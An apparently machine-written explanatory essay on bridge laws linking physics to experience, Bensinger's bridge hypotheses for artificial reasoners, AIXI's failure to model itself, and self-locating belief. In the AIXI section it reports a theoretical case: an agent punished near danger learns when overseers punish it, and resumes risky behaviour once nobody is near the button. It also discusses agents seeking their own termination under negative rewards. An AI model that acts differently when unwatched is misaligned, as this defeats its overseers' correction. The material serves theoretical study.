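# Bridge laws between physical descriptions and experience, and the pointer by which a mind refers to itself

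## What a bridge law is and why one might be needed

A bridge law is a principle linking physical or computational states to experiences. If our world has bridge laws, anyone who knew them could work out from the state of a brain what its owner sees or feels. Philosophers of mind have argued for decades about whether such laws exist. Since about 2013, a few researchers who study artificial reasoners theoretically have argued about the related question of whether a machine that models the world physically must also hold beliefs of this form before it can learn anything from its own data.

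Suppose a person looks up at a clear sky and sees blue, and a scientist has a complete physical description of the scene, down to the light reaching the retina, the firing of each cell in the visual cortex and the atoms inside those cells. With enough computing power, she could predict what the person's body will do next, including the mouth movements that produce the sounds "I see blue". She would find it harder to get from her description to what the person means by those sounds, because it contains no term for how the colour looks and covers many brains without marking any of them as "I". She would have to add a link from this kind of brain activity to the experience of blue, and she would have to know which brain is the speaker's. *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, a late 2013 post on the forum LessWrong, calls the missing piece "one last (hopefully simple!) step" from a brain that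 processes visual information to "I see blue".

### Bridge laws between scientific theories

The idea of a bridge law comes from the philosophy of science. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Ernest Nagel treated reduction as a kind of deduction, in which scientists derive the laws of one theory from those of a more basic one. His main example was the reduction of the theory of heat to the mechanics of molecules. The word "temperature" appears in the laws of gases but not in the mechanics of molecules, so no one can deduce a law about temperature from mechanics alone. Nagel therefore required an extra premise to connect the missing term to the basic theory. Later philosophers called such premises bridge laws.

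If we treat a simple gas as N molecules bouncing around a box, Newton's laws and some averaging over directions give PV = (2/3)NE, where P is the pressure, V the volume and E the mean kinetic energy of a molecule. The gas law that experimenters had found is PV = NkT, where T is the temperature and k a constant. We can deduce it from the first equation by substituting the bridge law E = (3/2)kT. Without the bridge law, the deduction gives a statement about kinetic energy but not about temperature.

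Nagel allowed that a premise like this might be a truth about meanings, a convention or a factual discovery. Many philosophers now read the temperature case as the discovery of an identity. On this reading, the temperature of a gas is its mean kinetic energy (solids and radiation need a more general account), and the bridge law connects two names for one quantity. The derivation still needs the bridge law as a premise, but the law doesn't correspond to anything in nature beyond that quantity.

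Can the experience of blue be linked to physics in the same way as temperature? Awret (2019), in *Neo-Naturalism, Conciliatory Explanations, and Spatiotemporal Surprises*, takes a middle position on the explanatory gap, philosopher Joseph Levine's name for the apparent lack of any explanation of experience from physical facts. He holds that physics can explain why this gap seems harder to close than similar gaps between scientific theories, but he does not fully explain consciousness in physical terms. *The Quantification Horizon Theory of Consciousness* (2017) points to one difference between experience and cases such as water. Chemistry's equations would still hold if the word "water" were removed. In the case of experience, scientists can measure the brain activity, but only the person who sees blue knows the quality from within. For temperature, instruments can measure both sides of the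 bridge law. This difference makes evidence about experience much harder to gather, but it leaves open whether there are two things to link or only one.

### The hard problem and psychophysical laws

David Chalmers made the best-known case for thinking that there are two. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), he set out what he called the hard problem, and in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) he contrasted it with "easy" problems, such as how the brain processes stimuli, integrates information and produces reports on its own states. These are easy only in the sense that researchers know what an answer would look like. *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* argues that to explain how a system performs a function, one need only specify a mechanism that plays the relevant role. Once scientists have done this for discrimination, integration, report and control, the question of why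 experience accompanies any of these functions may remain unanswered. In the example, a full account of how the brain sorts blue from green and produces the word "blue" would solve several easy problems, but one could still ask why the sorting feels like anything.

Chalmers concludes that no reductive explanation of consciousness can succeed and that materialism is false. Part of his argument uses the zombie, an imagined being that is physically identical to a conscious one but has no experience. He still takes consciousness to fall under natural laws, though these may differ in kind from the laws of physics, and he looks for psychophysical laws that connect physical processes to experience. These laws would leave physics unchanged, since he does not dispute that physical causes suffice to explain behaviour. One candidate is his principle of organizational invariance, which holds that any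 two systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have the same sort of experience, whatever they are made of.

Chalmers admits that he cannot prove there is a further, "hard" problem of consciousness, and that arguments about it often end with each side simply insisting it is right. In his informal surveys, people sided with him by two or three to one. These results are fair evidence that his intuition is common, but they only weakly support its truth.

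*Quanta and Qualia* (2016) describes such laws, if they exist, as a fairly compressed set of rules, like the laws of physics, that takes the physical state of a system, S, and yields the experience that goes with it, C(S). The rules need to be compressed because an endless table pairing brain states with experiences would record the correlations without explaining them. According to the paper, no available set of rules is remotely satisfactory by the standards of physics. It adds that the search is awkward because S is usually assumed to obey the same physical laws whatever form C(S) takes, so nobody needs C(S) to predict what S will do.

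*The Projective Wave Theory of Consciousness* (2024) divides the work of a bridge law between two laws. A selection law specifies which physical events in the brain lead to consciousness, and a decoding law specifies how the properties of those events relate to the properties of the experience. For the person under the sky, a selection law would include some of the activity in the cortex and exclude, say, the activity that regulates breathing, while a decoding law would explain why the person experiences blue and not yellow. The theory is speculative, but the distinction is useful even if the theory is wrong.

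It is also hard to say what should go on the physical side of a bridge law. The fundamental laws of physics relate simple quantities such as mass and charge. The states that go along with human experience are patterns across millions of cells, so a fundamental law about them would be unusual.

### Three questions under one word

People who argue about "the bridge" may have any of three questions in mind.

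The metaphysical question is whether nature contains laws, in addition to the laws of physics, that link physical states to experience. Chalmers thinks it does, but physicalists disagree because they hold that everything, including experience, is either physical or fixed by the physical facts.

The epistemological question is how a reasoner connects its data to its model of the world. A robot, for example, receives an array of numbers from its camera, while its model contains lamps, walls and perhaps atoms. To test the model against the numbers, it needs a bridge hypothesis, which is a revisable belief about how its data relate to the things in its model. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* describes the mismatch between data and model as a type error, a programmer's term for an attempt to combine incompatible kinds of data. The model concerns atoms or quantum fields, and the data arrive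 in a native format such as red-green. The robot need not be conscious for this to apply, and the post explicitly avoids assuming that it is.

Talk of experience may need translating into talk of physics. *puzzles for physicalists* considers the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Those rules cover everything that happens on the grid but contain no notion of seeing. To discuss the vision of an agent built out of cells, someone must propose a mapping from the concept of vision to patterns on the grid, and the post suggests judging such mappings by how well they fit. The translation may be especially hard for a phenomenal concept, which is a concept of an experience that a person has through having or recalling that experience. Someone who has never seen blue could master the physics of colour vision and still lack that concept of blue.

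These questions can have different answers. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, the January 2014 sequel to the LessWrong post, accepts that there is one physical world and rejects a deep divide between mind and matter, but still argues that a reasoner needs bridges. To learn from experience, a reasoner needs one process that takes in new information and another that holds and revises expectations. An agent without expectations would see a stream of colours but predict nothing, and an agent without input would have only frozen memories. With both processes but no bridge, an agent would collect data that never change its beliefs. The sequel compares this to walking, since the fact that there is only one Earth doesn't make one leg the best number for crossing it. The argument shows that the two processes must communicate somehow. It is less clear whether the link must be a separate, explicit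 hypothesis, and the sequel allows that some unfamiliar design might avoid one.

The reverse is also possible. A world governed by psychophysical laws could contain a very simple predictor that guesses its next input from earlier inputs without modeling what produces them. It would need no bridge hypotheses, because it would have no model to link its data to.

Settling the question about language would still leave the question about reasoners open. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* imagines an AI that decodes its visual field into 1s and 0s, then looks at its own transistors under a microscope and finds positive and negative voltages. The data and the hardware now have nearly the same form, but the AI still has to find out whether positive voltage corresponds to a 1 or a 0. Similarly, a reasoner that used the same words for perceived colours and for colours in the world would still have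 to compare the two.

Some physicalists keep the vocabulary of experience but deny that it refers to anything non-physical. In *Constructivism for Consciousness*, Halpin (2026) defends a physicalism of this general kind. He starts from David Lewis's view that the laws of nature are the statements in the best overall summary of the facts, and adapts it so that a perspective helps vindicate concepts that otherwise look suspect.

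A proof that robots need bridge hypotheses would therefore not be evidence for Chalmers's laws, and a convincing case that seeing blue is a brain process would not tell an engineer how a robot should relate its camera input to its model of the physical world. Much of the disagreement in this area comes from people switching between the questions without noticing.

### The parts of a theory that predicts experience

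To predict what someone will experience, a theory needs more than physics. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?*, a post of November 2025 that reconstructs an argument from a talk by the writer cube_flipper, divides such a theory into three parts:

- A **world description**: a complete physical model, including the laws by which the world changes.
- A **pointer**: the part that picks out which place or system in the world is the one whose experience the theory predicts.
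- A **reader program**: the part that turns the physical state at that place into predicted data or experience. The post calls it a "phenomenal bridge".

To use the theory, the reasoner first runs the world description to get the state of the world at some moment. The pointer then selects a region of the world, and the reader program takes that region's physical state and returns a prediction, which the reasoner compares with what it observes. Suppose the theory predicts a blue sky and the reasoner sees a grey one. The reasoner cannot tell from this mismatch alone whether the world description has the weather wrong, the pointer has selected someone in a different place, or the reader program has mixed up the colours.

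The case for a separate pointer rests on an old puzzle about someone who knows the entire physical history of the universe but not where or when in it she is. On finding out, she seems to learn something, although she already knew every physical fact. A selection law would not give her this information, because it would mark her conscious events and everyone else's in the same way.

It is less obvious that the pointer and the reader program must be separate. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* concedes that prediction alone requires only a world and a function that extracts one's own observations from it. Splitting that function in two adds the assumptions that the reasoner has a location and that the same reader program also works at other locations. The post compares such a program to a law of physics that holds everywhere. A reader program that works at every location is a candidate bridge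 law and has implications for other people's experience, while one tuned to a single brain only predicts that person's observations.

The ghost pointer is a mind's way of referring to itself within its world model. It marks something in the model as "me" without adding an object to the world the model describes. In the example, it would supply the "I" of "I see blue". It does not seem to supply the blue, though philosophical theories of self-reference differ on how much else the "I" involves.

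Computationalism and the physical-property view differ on what the reader program should read. Computationalism holds that what a system experiences depends only on which computations it carries out. On the physical-property view, a specific physical property, such as the structure of an electromagnetic field, determines experience. A computationalist's reader program has to detect from raw physics which computations a system implements, meaning carries out, before it can return an experience. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* describes defining implementation as an unsolved technical problem. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, describes computationalism as the dominant view in debates about AI consciousness and argues that it is mistaken about how physics relates to information.

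Some texts, including the 2025 post, call the physical-property view "physicalist", which is confusing because most computationalists are also physicalists in the wider sense of the word. Chalmers is an exception. He rejects physicalism but argues that running an appropriate program gives rise to a conscious mind. In his view, the bridge law is an addition to physics and links experience to organization.

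Whole theories of this kind can be compared by description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces a given output. A million alternating zeros and ones have a tiny description length because a one-line program prints them, while the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction based on program length. It considers every program that fits the data so far and gives each a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits, so each added bit halves the weight. It then averages the programs' predictions using those weights. No computer can carry out this method in full. Its appeal in this debate is that it measures the world description, the pointer and the reader program all in bits, and added length in any of them lowers a theory's weight.

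### How designers of artificial reasoners met the question

Researchers studying artificial reasoners also ran into the problem with Solomonoff induction. Its best-known extension is AIXI, an idealised agent that uses the method to choose actions as well as to predict. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe that traditional models of rational action place the agent outside its environment. Such an agent, connected to its environment only by inputs and outputs, is called Cartesian. *Embedded Agency* describes AIXI as consisting of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than the world it reasons about, because the environments are computable and AIXI is not. A Cartesian agent has no reason to look for itself in its model, because the model does not contain it.

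A real machine is part of the world it models. Its physical memory and sensors can break or change, and some of its predictions depend on them. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* describes the problem of naturalized induction, which is that the leading models of learning do not let a reasoner treat its own computations as processes in the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky first set out the ideas on Facebook, and Rob Bensinger turned them into a series of posts, beginning with an imaginary agent called Cai that lives on a small grid of tiles. Their interest was in engineering, and "experience" in these posts covers any internal fact that a reasoner uses to update its beliefs, even a reading of how much memory it is using.

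That usage brought the designers to a structure philosophers already knew, in which a principle connects a physical description to something in a mind's own format. The two problems still differ, because a memory reading raises no hard problem. The argument in *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* tries to draw conclusions about the true theory of consciousness from the reader program that best predicts a reasoner's data, which requires an explicit premise that the two are the same theory. The post's writer does not object to this premise and suspects there is more to it. But a physicalist who thinks bridges are conveniences for the reasoner that match nothing in the world has good reason not to accept it.

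## How a reasoner links its data to its model of the world

Rob Bensinger's series on bridges begins with a small prediction problem. In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, the imaginary agent Cai has seen four groups of coloured patches, where C stands for cyan, Y for yellow and M for magenta:

CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY

To predict the fifth group, Cai models a world that could have caused the colours. It needs one hypothesis about how that world changes and another, the bridge, about how the world's states turn into colours. The choice of bridge affects which physics Cai accepts and what it expects to see next.

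### Two hypotheses that fit the same data

Cai starts by assuming that its world is a closed three-by-three grid of tiles, that each tile is white, black or grey, and that fixed local laws govern how the tiles change. It also assumes that it is a black tile in the centre. No influence travels diagonally in this world, so Cai can sense only the four tiles that share an edge with it and has to infer what is in the corners. Because the colours arrive in fours, Cai guesses that each group shows its neighbours in the order south, west, north, east.

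Hypothesis A has a simple bridge. A black tile looks cyan, a white tile looks yellow and a grey tile looks magenta. Its physics is more complicated, with two laws that each have an exception:

- Adjacent grey and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile with a white tile on one side and a grey tile on the opposite side turns black.
- A black tile between two white tiles turns white, except that it stays black if it also touches a third white tile.

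Hypothesis B's only physical law is that adjacent grey and white tiles swap shades, and nothing else changes. The complication is in the bridge, which uses the same three conversions plus a rule that a grey tile to the north looks cyan, as if it were black.

Applying each set of laws step by step gives the histories below. Each entry lists the rows of the grid from top to bottom, with w for white, b for black and g for grey. Cai is the middle letter of the middle row.

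| Moment | Colours | Grid under A | Grid under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CYYM | www / wbg / bbb | www / wbg / bbb |
| 2 | CYYY | wwg / wbw / bbb | wwg / wbw / bbb |
| 3 | CYCM | wbw / wbg / bbb | wgw / wbg / bbb |
| 4 (now) | CYYY | wwg / wbw / bbb | gwg / wbw / bbb |
| 5 (next) | A: CYCM, B: CMCM | wbw / wbg / bbb | wgw / gbg / bbb |

Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen, and they agree about the grid for the first two moments. At moment 3 Cai sees cyan to the north. Under A the northern tile has turned black, while under B it has turned grey and only looks black. As a result, by moment 4 the upper-left corner is white under A and grey under B. Cai can't see the corners, so it sees the same four colours under both hypotheses. One step later the difference reaches the western tile, which stays white under A and turns grey under B. Cai should expect to see yellow in the west if A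 is right and magenta if B is right.

The next group will distinguish between them. Until it arrives, the data favor neither, and Cai's expectations depend on how it weighs a simple bridge against simple physics. It would choose B if it cared only about simple physics and A if it cared only about a simple bridge. A and B also describe different worlds, since black tiles can appear and disappear under A but are permanent under B.

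### Weighing the bridge against the physics

A reasoner can get this trade-off wrong in either direction. If complicated bridges carry no penalty, any model of the world can fit any data. Bensinger's example is a universe consisting of a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some complex experience. Cai could similarly propose a single white tile that never changes and a bridge that lists how the tile looks at each moment: CYYM, then CYYY, and so on. The physics is very simple, but the bridge only repeats Cai's record of past experiences, so it makes no prediction for moment 5 unless someone adds another line.

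If the reasoner demands too much simplicity from its bridge, it will conclude that the world is made of things shaped like its own mental states. The bridge is then trivial, because things exist just as the reasoner experiences them. For Cai, such a world would be a row of four coloured patches with no corners. If each state of this world determined the next, CYYY would always be followed by the same state. It was followed by CYCM last time, so Cai would have to expect CYCM again. Cai couldn't state Hypothesis B, because it says that the two CYYY moments differed in a place Cai can't see. A reasoner with this preference gives up hidden causes, which most of science depends on.

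The obvious remedy is to penalise the complexity of the physics and the bridge together. A diary-like bridge would then receive about as large a penalty as the data it lists. The Cai example shows that complexity in the bridge must be balanced against complexity in the physics, but how much weight each should get remains open. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger admits that a designer might set these penalties wrongly, and he calls bridge hypotheses "extremely awkward" partly for this reason.

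### Links to the environment and links to hardware

The bridges in A and B connect Cai's data to its surroundings. They have to translate both the type and the arrangement of the data, since Cai receives a row of colours and models a square of shades. But Cai must also be running on something, and a single tile with three possible states cannot store a set of hypotheses about a grid. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* concludes that either Cai's computations happen outside the grid, as though someone had plugged Cai into a simulation, or the world is far more complex than Cai's model of it.

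To predict its own behaviour, Cai eventually needs a second kind of bridge, from its data to the hardware it runs on. An environmental bridge might be the rule that a grey tile in the east looks magenta. A hardware bridge would identify which state of Cai's circuits amounts to seeing magenta. If a faulty sensor puts the circuits into that state while the eastern tile is white, only the hardware bridge correctly predicts that Cai sees magenta.

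People aren't born knowing their own hardware bridge either. Aristotle thought the brain was an organ for cooling the blood, and later scientists had to examine brain tissue through microscopes, using their own eyes and visual cortex, before they could work out that they were seeing with the same kind of tissue. Bensinger adds that bridges can involve things other than sensation, such as by linking a decision to a movement, or an internal reading of memory use to a fact about the world. A machine that senses itself using a certain amount of memory can infer that the universe contains a machine with at least that much.

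The designers could try to avoid the problem by giving the machine the correct bridge at the start and not letting it revise that bridge. Bensinger calls such a rule a bridge axiom. One difficulty is that the designers don't know the correct bridge. They would have to be certain how the machine's data arise from physics, and therefore certain about the physics. If they wrote the axiom in terms of quantum fields and the machine later found evidence that fields are made of something else, the axiom would tie its data to the wrong level of description.

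Even if the axiom was correct at first, a change to the hardware can make it false. Suppose a technician crosses two of Cai's wires, so that signals from the east arrive in the western slot. If Cai can revise its bridge, it can consider that its wiring has changed, and it will give that explanation more weight after a few surprising groups of colours. With an axiom, it has to explain the same data by changing its model of the world, and it will start inventing laws under which tiles jump from one side of Cai to the other.

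No agent can treat everything as revisable, and Bensinger accepts that a reasoner needs some built-in starting assumptions to work at all. But he objects to building in a detailed factual claim about the machine's own construction, because evidence should settle that sort of claim.

### Why AIXI cannot find itself in its model

In *Naturalized Induction*, Bensinger (2020) asks that a naturalized reasoner treat itself, its data and its hypotheses as reducible to the physical things it posits. Bensinger's main example of a reasoner with a fixed bridge is AIXI, and he uses its failures to motivate work on naturalized induction.

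Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that takes in AIXI's actions and returns its observations and rewards. On each cycle, AIXI receives an observation and a reward and updates the programs' weights by Solomonoff induction. It then works out which plan has the highest expected total reward and carries out that plan's first action.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this arrangement with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He can hold every possible game in his mind, but he never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can reach the brain he uses to play it. Hutter, who devised AIXI, accepts the comparison. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he and Wyeth call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

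Part of the difficulty is that AIXI is more powerful than any environment it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if AIXI's environment contains another AIXI, the true environment is not among the first AIXI's hypotheses. A limited version called AIXItl is computable because it considers only programs below a certain length and running time, but it is too big to be one of those programs.

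This difficulty is less decisive than it looks, because a small program can represent general truths about a larger one, just as a brain can think about a galaxy. Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, makes this point in *The Problem with AIXI*, a 2014 dialogue in Bensinger's series. The other character, Rob, speaks for Bensinger and Yudkowsky.

Rob's deeper complaint is about the form of AIXI's hypotheses. AIXI's bridge axiom is that its data are whatever the environment program outputs. It cannot consider the hypothesis that sensing a "4" is the same event as some pattern of bits inside that program. Its actions also enter the program from outside, so it has no hypothesis in which a particular chip in the world computes its choices. AIXI might learn a great deal about that chip through a camera and still expect its future choices to come from an undamaged reasoner after the chip is gone.

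In the standard illustration, a robot running something like AIXI considers dropping an anvil on its own computer. It can predict what its camera will show until impact. A human onlooker expects the robot's experiences to stop there, but according to Rob, AIXI predicts more data, perhaps the same view of the laboratory or a better one with the casing gone.

Xia suggests several repairs, one of which is that the programmers could punish AIXI whenever it goes near something dangerous. Rob answers that this would teach AIXI when the programmers punish it rather than what is dangerous. AIXI would notice hands moving towards the punishment button and, once nobody was near the button, would have reason to test the cliff edge again.

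Xia also proposes adding programs that halt, or that print a special symbol for death and nothing afterwards. Rob replies that AIXI would still favour programs that continue, because a program needs extra bits to specify an ending that the data has not yet suggested. Xia points to the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, which a Solomonoff reasoner could well expect to reach zero and stay there. Rob concedes the example but doubts that a robot's experiences would decline in such a regular pattern as it approached a cliff.

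### The specialists' replies

Bensinger posted comments from three anonymous AIXI specialists, who thought he had overstated his case. One saw no real difference between receiving no more observations and receiving "black" or "nothing" forever with a fixed reward, which AIXI can certainly represent. This specialist also pointed out that any learner might drop an anvil on itself before learning that anvils are dangerous. Another wrote that AIXI's hypotheses already include programs whose output stops, and that this amounts to a belief in death. They guessed that suitable experience could bring AIXI's estimated chance of dying close to 1, and thought the guess worth formally proving or disproving. The third accepted that AIXI has faults but was more worried that it sometimes stops exploring too soon.

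Two years later, Martin, Everitt and Hutter supplied much of the missing mathematics in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities AIXI assigns to its next percept can add up to less than 1. If it assigns 0.6 to a light screen and 0.3 to a dark one, 0.1 is missing. They interpret this missing probability as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die.

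They then prove that an agent maximising its reward behaves identically if we replace this missing probability with a permanent state that gives zero reward. This supports the specialist who equated death with an endless blank, as long as the blank gives no reward. It also shows that Bensinger's 2014 account wrongly left endings out of AIXI's hypotheses. *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, a later defence on LessWrong, makes the same correction, noting that a program can produce a finite string of percepts and then loop for ever.

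*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example of an agent that takes its own possible end into account. One action is safe and gives a reward of 1 each time, while the other gives 2 but has a one-half chance of ending everything. If the reward at step t is weighted by 2^-t, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the agent plays safe even though it has no concept of hardware.

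Martin and colleagues prove that, because death is worth zero, an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death if its other rewards are positive and seek it if they are negative. Shifting the reward scale from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore makes death the best outcome available instead of the worst.

Surviving also leads AIXI to underestimate its chance of dying. For each risky environment, its mixture contains a safe counterpart that never kills it and makes the same predictions about what it will see if it survives. Suppose the true risk of death is one in ten at every step. Each time AIXI survives, the weight of the risky hypothesis relative to the safe one is multiplied by 0.9. This ratio falls to about 12 per cent of its original value after 20 steps and about half of 1 per cent after 50. Only dying could count in favour of the risky hypothesis, and AIXI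 cannot learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that, along the path AIXI actually takes, its estimated chance of death tends to zero whatever the true chance is.

The theorem counts against the guess that experience could make AIXI nearly certain of its death. It concerns the long run, so it doesn't rule out a high estimate at a particular moment, but such estimates can't keep recurring. AIXI may still go on believing that an action it has never tried would be fatal. If jumping off a cliff means certain death and AIXI always stays on the path, surviving there gives it no evidence about the cliff.

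The missing probability probably has little to do with death, either. It appears because no algorithm can identify in advance which programs will get stuck. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of dying, and find it just as natural to read it as ignorance about what comes next. AIXI can represent the end of its data, but it still needs to connect that end with being destroyed by an anvil. In a comment on the series, Bensinger notes that a complete bridge hypothesis should specify which physical states correspond to having no data.

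AIXI may be able to make this connection more easily than Bensinger allows. A commenter under *Building Phenomenological Bridges* observes that a good program for predicting a robot's data would probably simulate the physical world and then apply a function that finds the robot and reads its input. That function is a bridge, and AIXI would compare many versions of it. If AIXI had watched anvils crush other robots' cameras, a short program could apply the same physics to AIXI's own camera. The axiom that data are program output is fixed, but the bridges inside the programs can be revised. However, a function that reads the electric field at certain points would still return numbers after the circuits there had been smashed, so AIXI might expect noise instead of nothing.

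The specialist who equated death with a blank made a similar argument about damage to the computer. If the robot's wiring changes after step 718, so that a command to move the left arm moves the right one, AIXI can learn this as a fact about the environment. This approach works for any computable change to AIXI's inputs or outputs, but it is much less natural for a change to the reasoning itself. If a blow to the chip makes the robot reason badly, AIXI has to model itself as still reasoning well while the environment distorts its commands. Its predictions might be right, but it would have no reason to conclude that repairing or upgrading the chip could improve its reasoning. The specialist replied that the ideal AIXI needs no upgrade, which is true, but any machine that could be built would benefit from one.

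In a comment on Bensinger's *Bridge Collapse* (2014), V_V argued that Bensinger had conflated two problems. One is how to learn in a world where some mistakes are irreversible, which V_V doubted has any general solution without prior knowledge or supervision. The other is how to plan when actions may alter the agent, which V_V thought computable relatives of AIXI could handle by representing themselves as part of the environment. The distinction seems right, and it makes the anvil example a poor test case, because a perfectly naturalized robot that knew nothing about anvils might drop one on itself too. Bensinger replied that a reasoner needs to know everything useful about the physical conditions for its computations, and that knowing when it will die is only part of this.

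The most direct repair is to let AIXI predict its own actions along with its observations, so that a single program might explain both. Wyeth and Hutter proved that this version can fail even in a very simple environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and the environment returns the same number. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never converges on this rule. These sequences are uncomputable and constructed to make the predictor fail, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever produce one itself. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities to add up to 1 lets the agent learn any deterministic environment.

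Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which gives the agent and its hypotheses access to the same special oracle. This removes the obstacle of computational power, because the agent is no more powerful than the environments it considers. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited time to think, so it is unclear how it would evaluate improvements to its own hardware. *responses to all criticisms of aixi* concedes that the original AIXI is Cartesian and does not improve itself, but says a small modification should fix this. It adds that people survived for thousands of years as dualists.

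### Perceptions and hypotheses in a physical world

Bensinger had already considered a more basic objection, that an agent that fully understood itself should be able to merge its picture of its own mind with its picture of physics and discard the bridge between them. If the world is purely physical, the agent's perceptions and hypotheses are both physical events in the agent, and perfectly accurate beliefs ought to look just like the world.

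In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger accepts that when an agent sees cyan, its experience may simply be an event in its circuits. But the agent would still have to use its perceptions to revise its hypotheses, so the two would have different functions. If it mistook a hypothesis for a perception, it would count its own guess as evidence that the guess was right. Bensinger concludes that an agent's model of its own thinking must distinguish perceptions from hypotheses, or its reasoning about itself will be systematically wrong.

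Another commenter on the series asked where this line would fall in a machine built of gears and pulleys. No gear is marked as part of the data, so the line seems to exist only in our description of the machine. Bensinger's argument can still hold, because it requires only that the parts do different things. Some movements of the gears change the machine's expectations and others store them, even if a few do both.

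The argument doesn't show that the link between data and beliefs must be a separate bridge hypothesis. A program that simulates a world and reads off one robot's input provides this link without storing it separately. Bensinger himself mentions a possible exception, updateless decision theory, which doesn't use updatable hypotheses.

The argument also doesn't establish any extra laws of nature. Bensinger notes that a bridge can connect two senses, as in "I see yellow whenever I taste isoamyl acetate", and nobody would take that for a fundamental law. Likewise, if Hypothesis B is true, the only law of Cai's world is that adjacent grey and white tiles swap shades. Northern greys register as cyan because of how Cai is built, and an engineer with a full physical description of Cai could work this out. Cai needs a hypothesis about it only because it lacks that description.

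Cai would have the same need to update its beliefs whether or not it consciously experienced cyan. Chalmers could object that the engineer's account leaves the hard problem untouched, and he may be right.

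## How a mind picks itself out in its model of the world

Cai began by assuming that it was the black tile in the centre of its grid. Three other tiles were also black, and if Cai had not known which black tile it was, it could have inferred much less about the grid from its four colours. A reasoner whose map shows every object still has to know which one it is. Philosophers have studied this kind of knowledge for decades, mostly through stories about people who lack it.

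### The shopper and the two gods

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap, until Perry realised that the torn sack was in his own cart. He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He stopped following the trail because he came to believe something new, which he would have put as "I am making a mess".

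Perry argues that no belief without the "I" explains why he stopped. A man who had forgotten his own name could believe that John Perry was making a mess and keep walking. The belief explains his stopping only if he also believes "I am John Perry", which brings the "I" back. Replacing the "I" with a description also fails. Perry might have thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store, forgetting that he had shaved and gone to a different shop. His belief that the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store was making a mess would then have been false, even though he was right that he himself was making one. Even a belief about the right man might not have made him stop. If he had taken his own reflection for another shopper, he would have believed that that man was making a mess and sped up to catch him.

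An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. Perry calls the "I" in his new belief an essential indexical because the belief no longer explains his behavior if another term for him replaces "I". Other indexicals can be essential too. A professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon stays in his office until he believes that it starts now. Two lost campers can agree on every sentence in their guidebook but still disagree about which lake is in front of them.

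Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, describes two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is, perhaps because both see every part of the world equally well. Perry's shopper doesn't know everything about the supermarket, so he may lack only some ordinary fact. The gods have no more facts to learn, so Lewis concludes that they lack some other kind of knowledge.

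Some philosophers would reply that there is another possible world exactly like this one, except that the two gods have traded places. On their view, a god who doesn't know which mountain he is on doesn't know which of the two worlds is his. Lewis answers that even if the god knew which world was his, that world would still contain two mountains, and he might not know which one he lived on.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) points out that arguments from ignorance need cases as strange as that of the gods, because ordinary people nearly always have some description that fits only them. Arguments from differences in behaviour can use more ordinary cases. In another of Perry's examples, two hikers both believe that a bear is attacking the first of them. The first curls up into a ball and the second runs for help. Their shared picture of the scene doesn't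 explain why they act differently.

### Belief as locating oneself

Philosophers often represent a belief by the set of possible worlds in which it is true. As a person learns more, she rules out more worlds. Lewis proposes that believers locate themselves within worlds as well as among them, and that to believe anything is to ascribe a property to oneself. Someone who believes that glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to herself the property of living in a world where it does. Either everyone in her world has that property or nobody does. But if a world contains two gods, and one of them believes that he lives on the tallest mountain, he ascribes to himself a property that he may have and the other may lack.

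Sets can express the same idea. A centred world is a triple ⟨w, t, i⟩, where w is a possible world, t is a time and i is an individual who exists in w at t. Each property F corresponds to the set of triples in which i has F at t in w. An ordinary proposition P corresponds to the set of all triples whose world is in P, so it never distinguishes between two individuals in the same world. "I live on the tallest mountain" can distinguish between them, because it can be true of one and false of the other.

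If a is the god on the tallest mountain and b is the god on the coldest, each god's belief state at time t is the set {⟨w, t, a⟩, ⟨w, t, b⟩}. When a finds out which god he is, he removes the second triple, but w is the only world in his belief state both before and after. The triples include a time because people can also be unsure what time it is. Lewis's insomniac, for example, knows that he will lie awake all night on a certain date and still wonders what time it is.

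Centred worlds fit easily into standard decision theory, because an agent can assign probabilities and values to them just as it can to whole worlds. Lewis illustrates this with an amnesiac lost in a library. He has worked out that he is either in Stanford's library, where he must go down to get out, or in Harvard's, where he must go up, and that another amnesiac is lost in the other library. A world in which both go down is good for him if he is at Stanford and bad if he is at Harvard. Both cases are in the same world, about 3,000 miles apart, so he cannot deliberate properly if he assigns values only to whole worlds.

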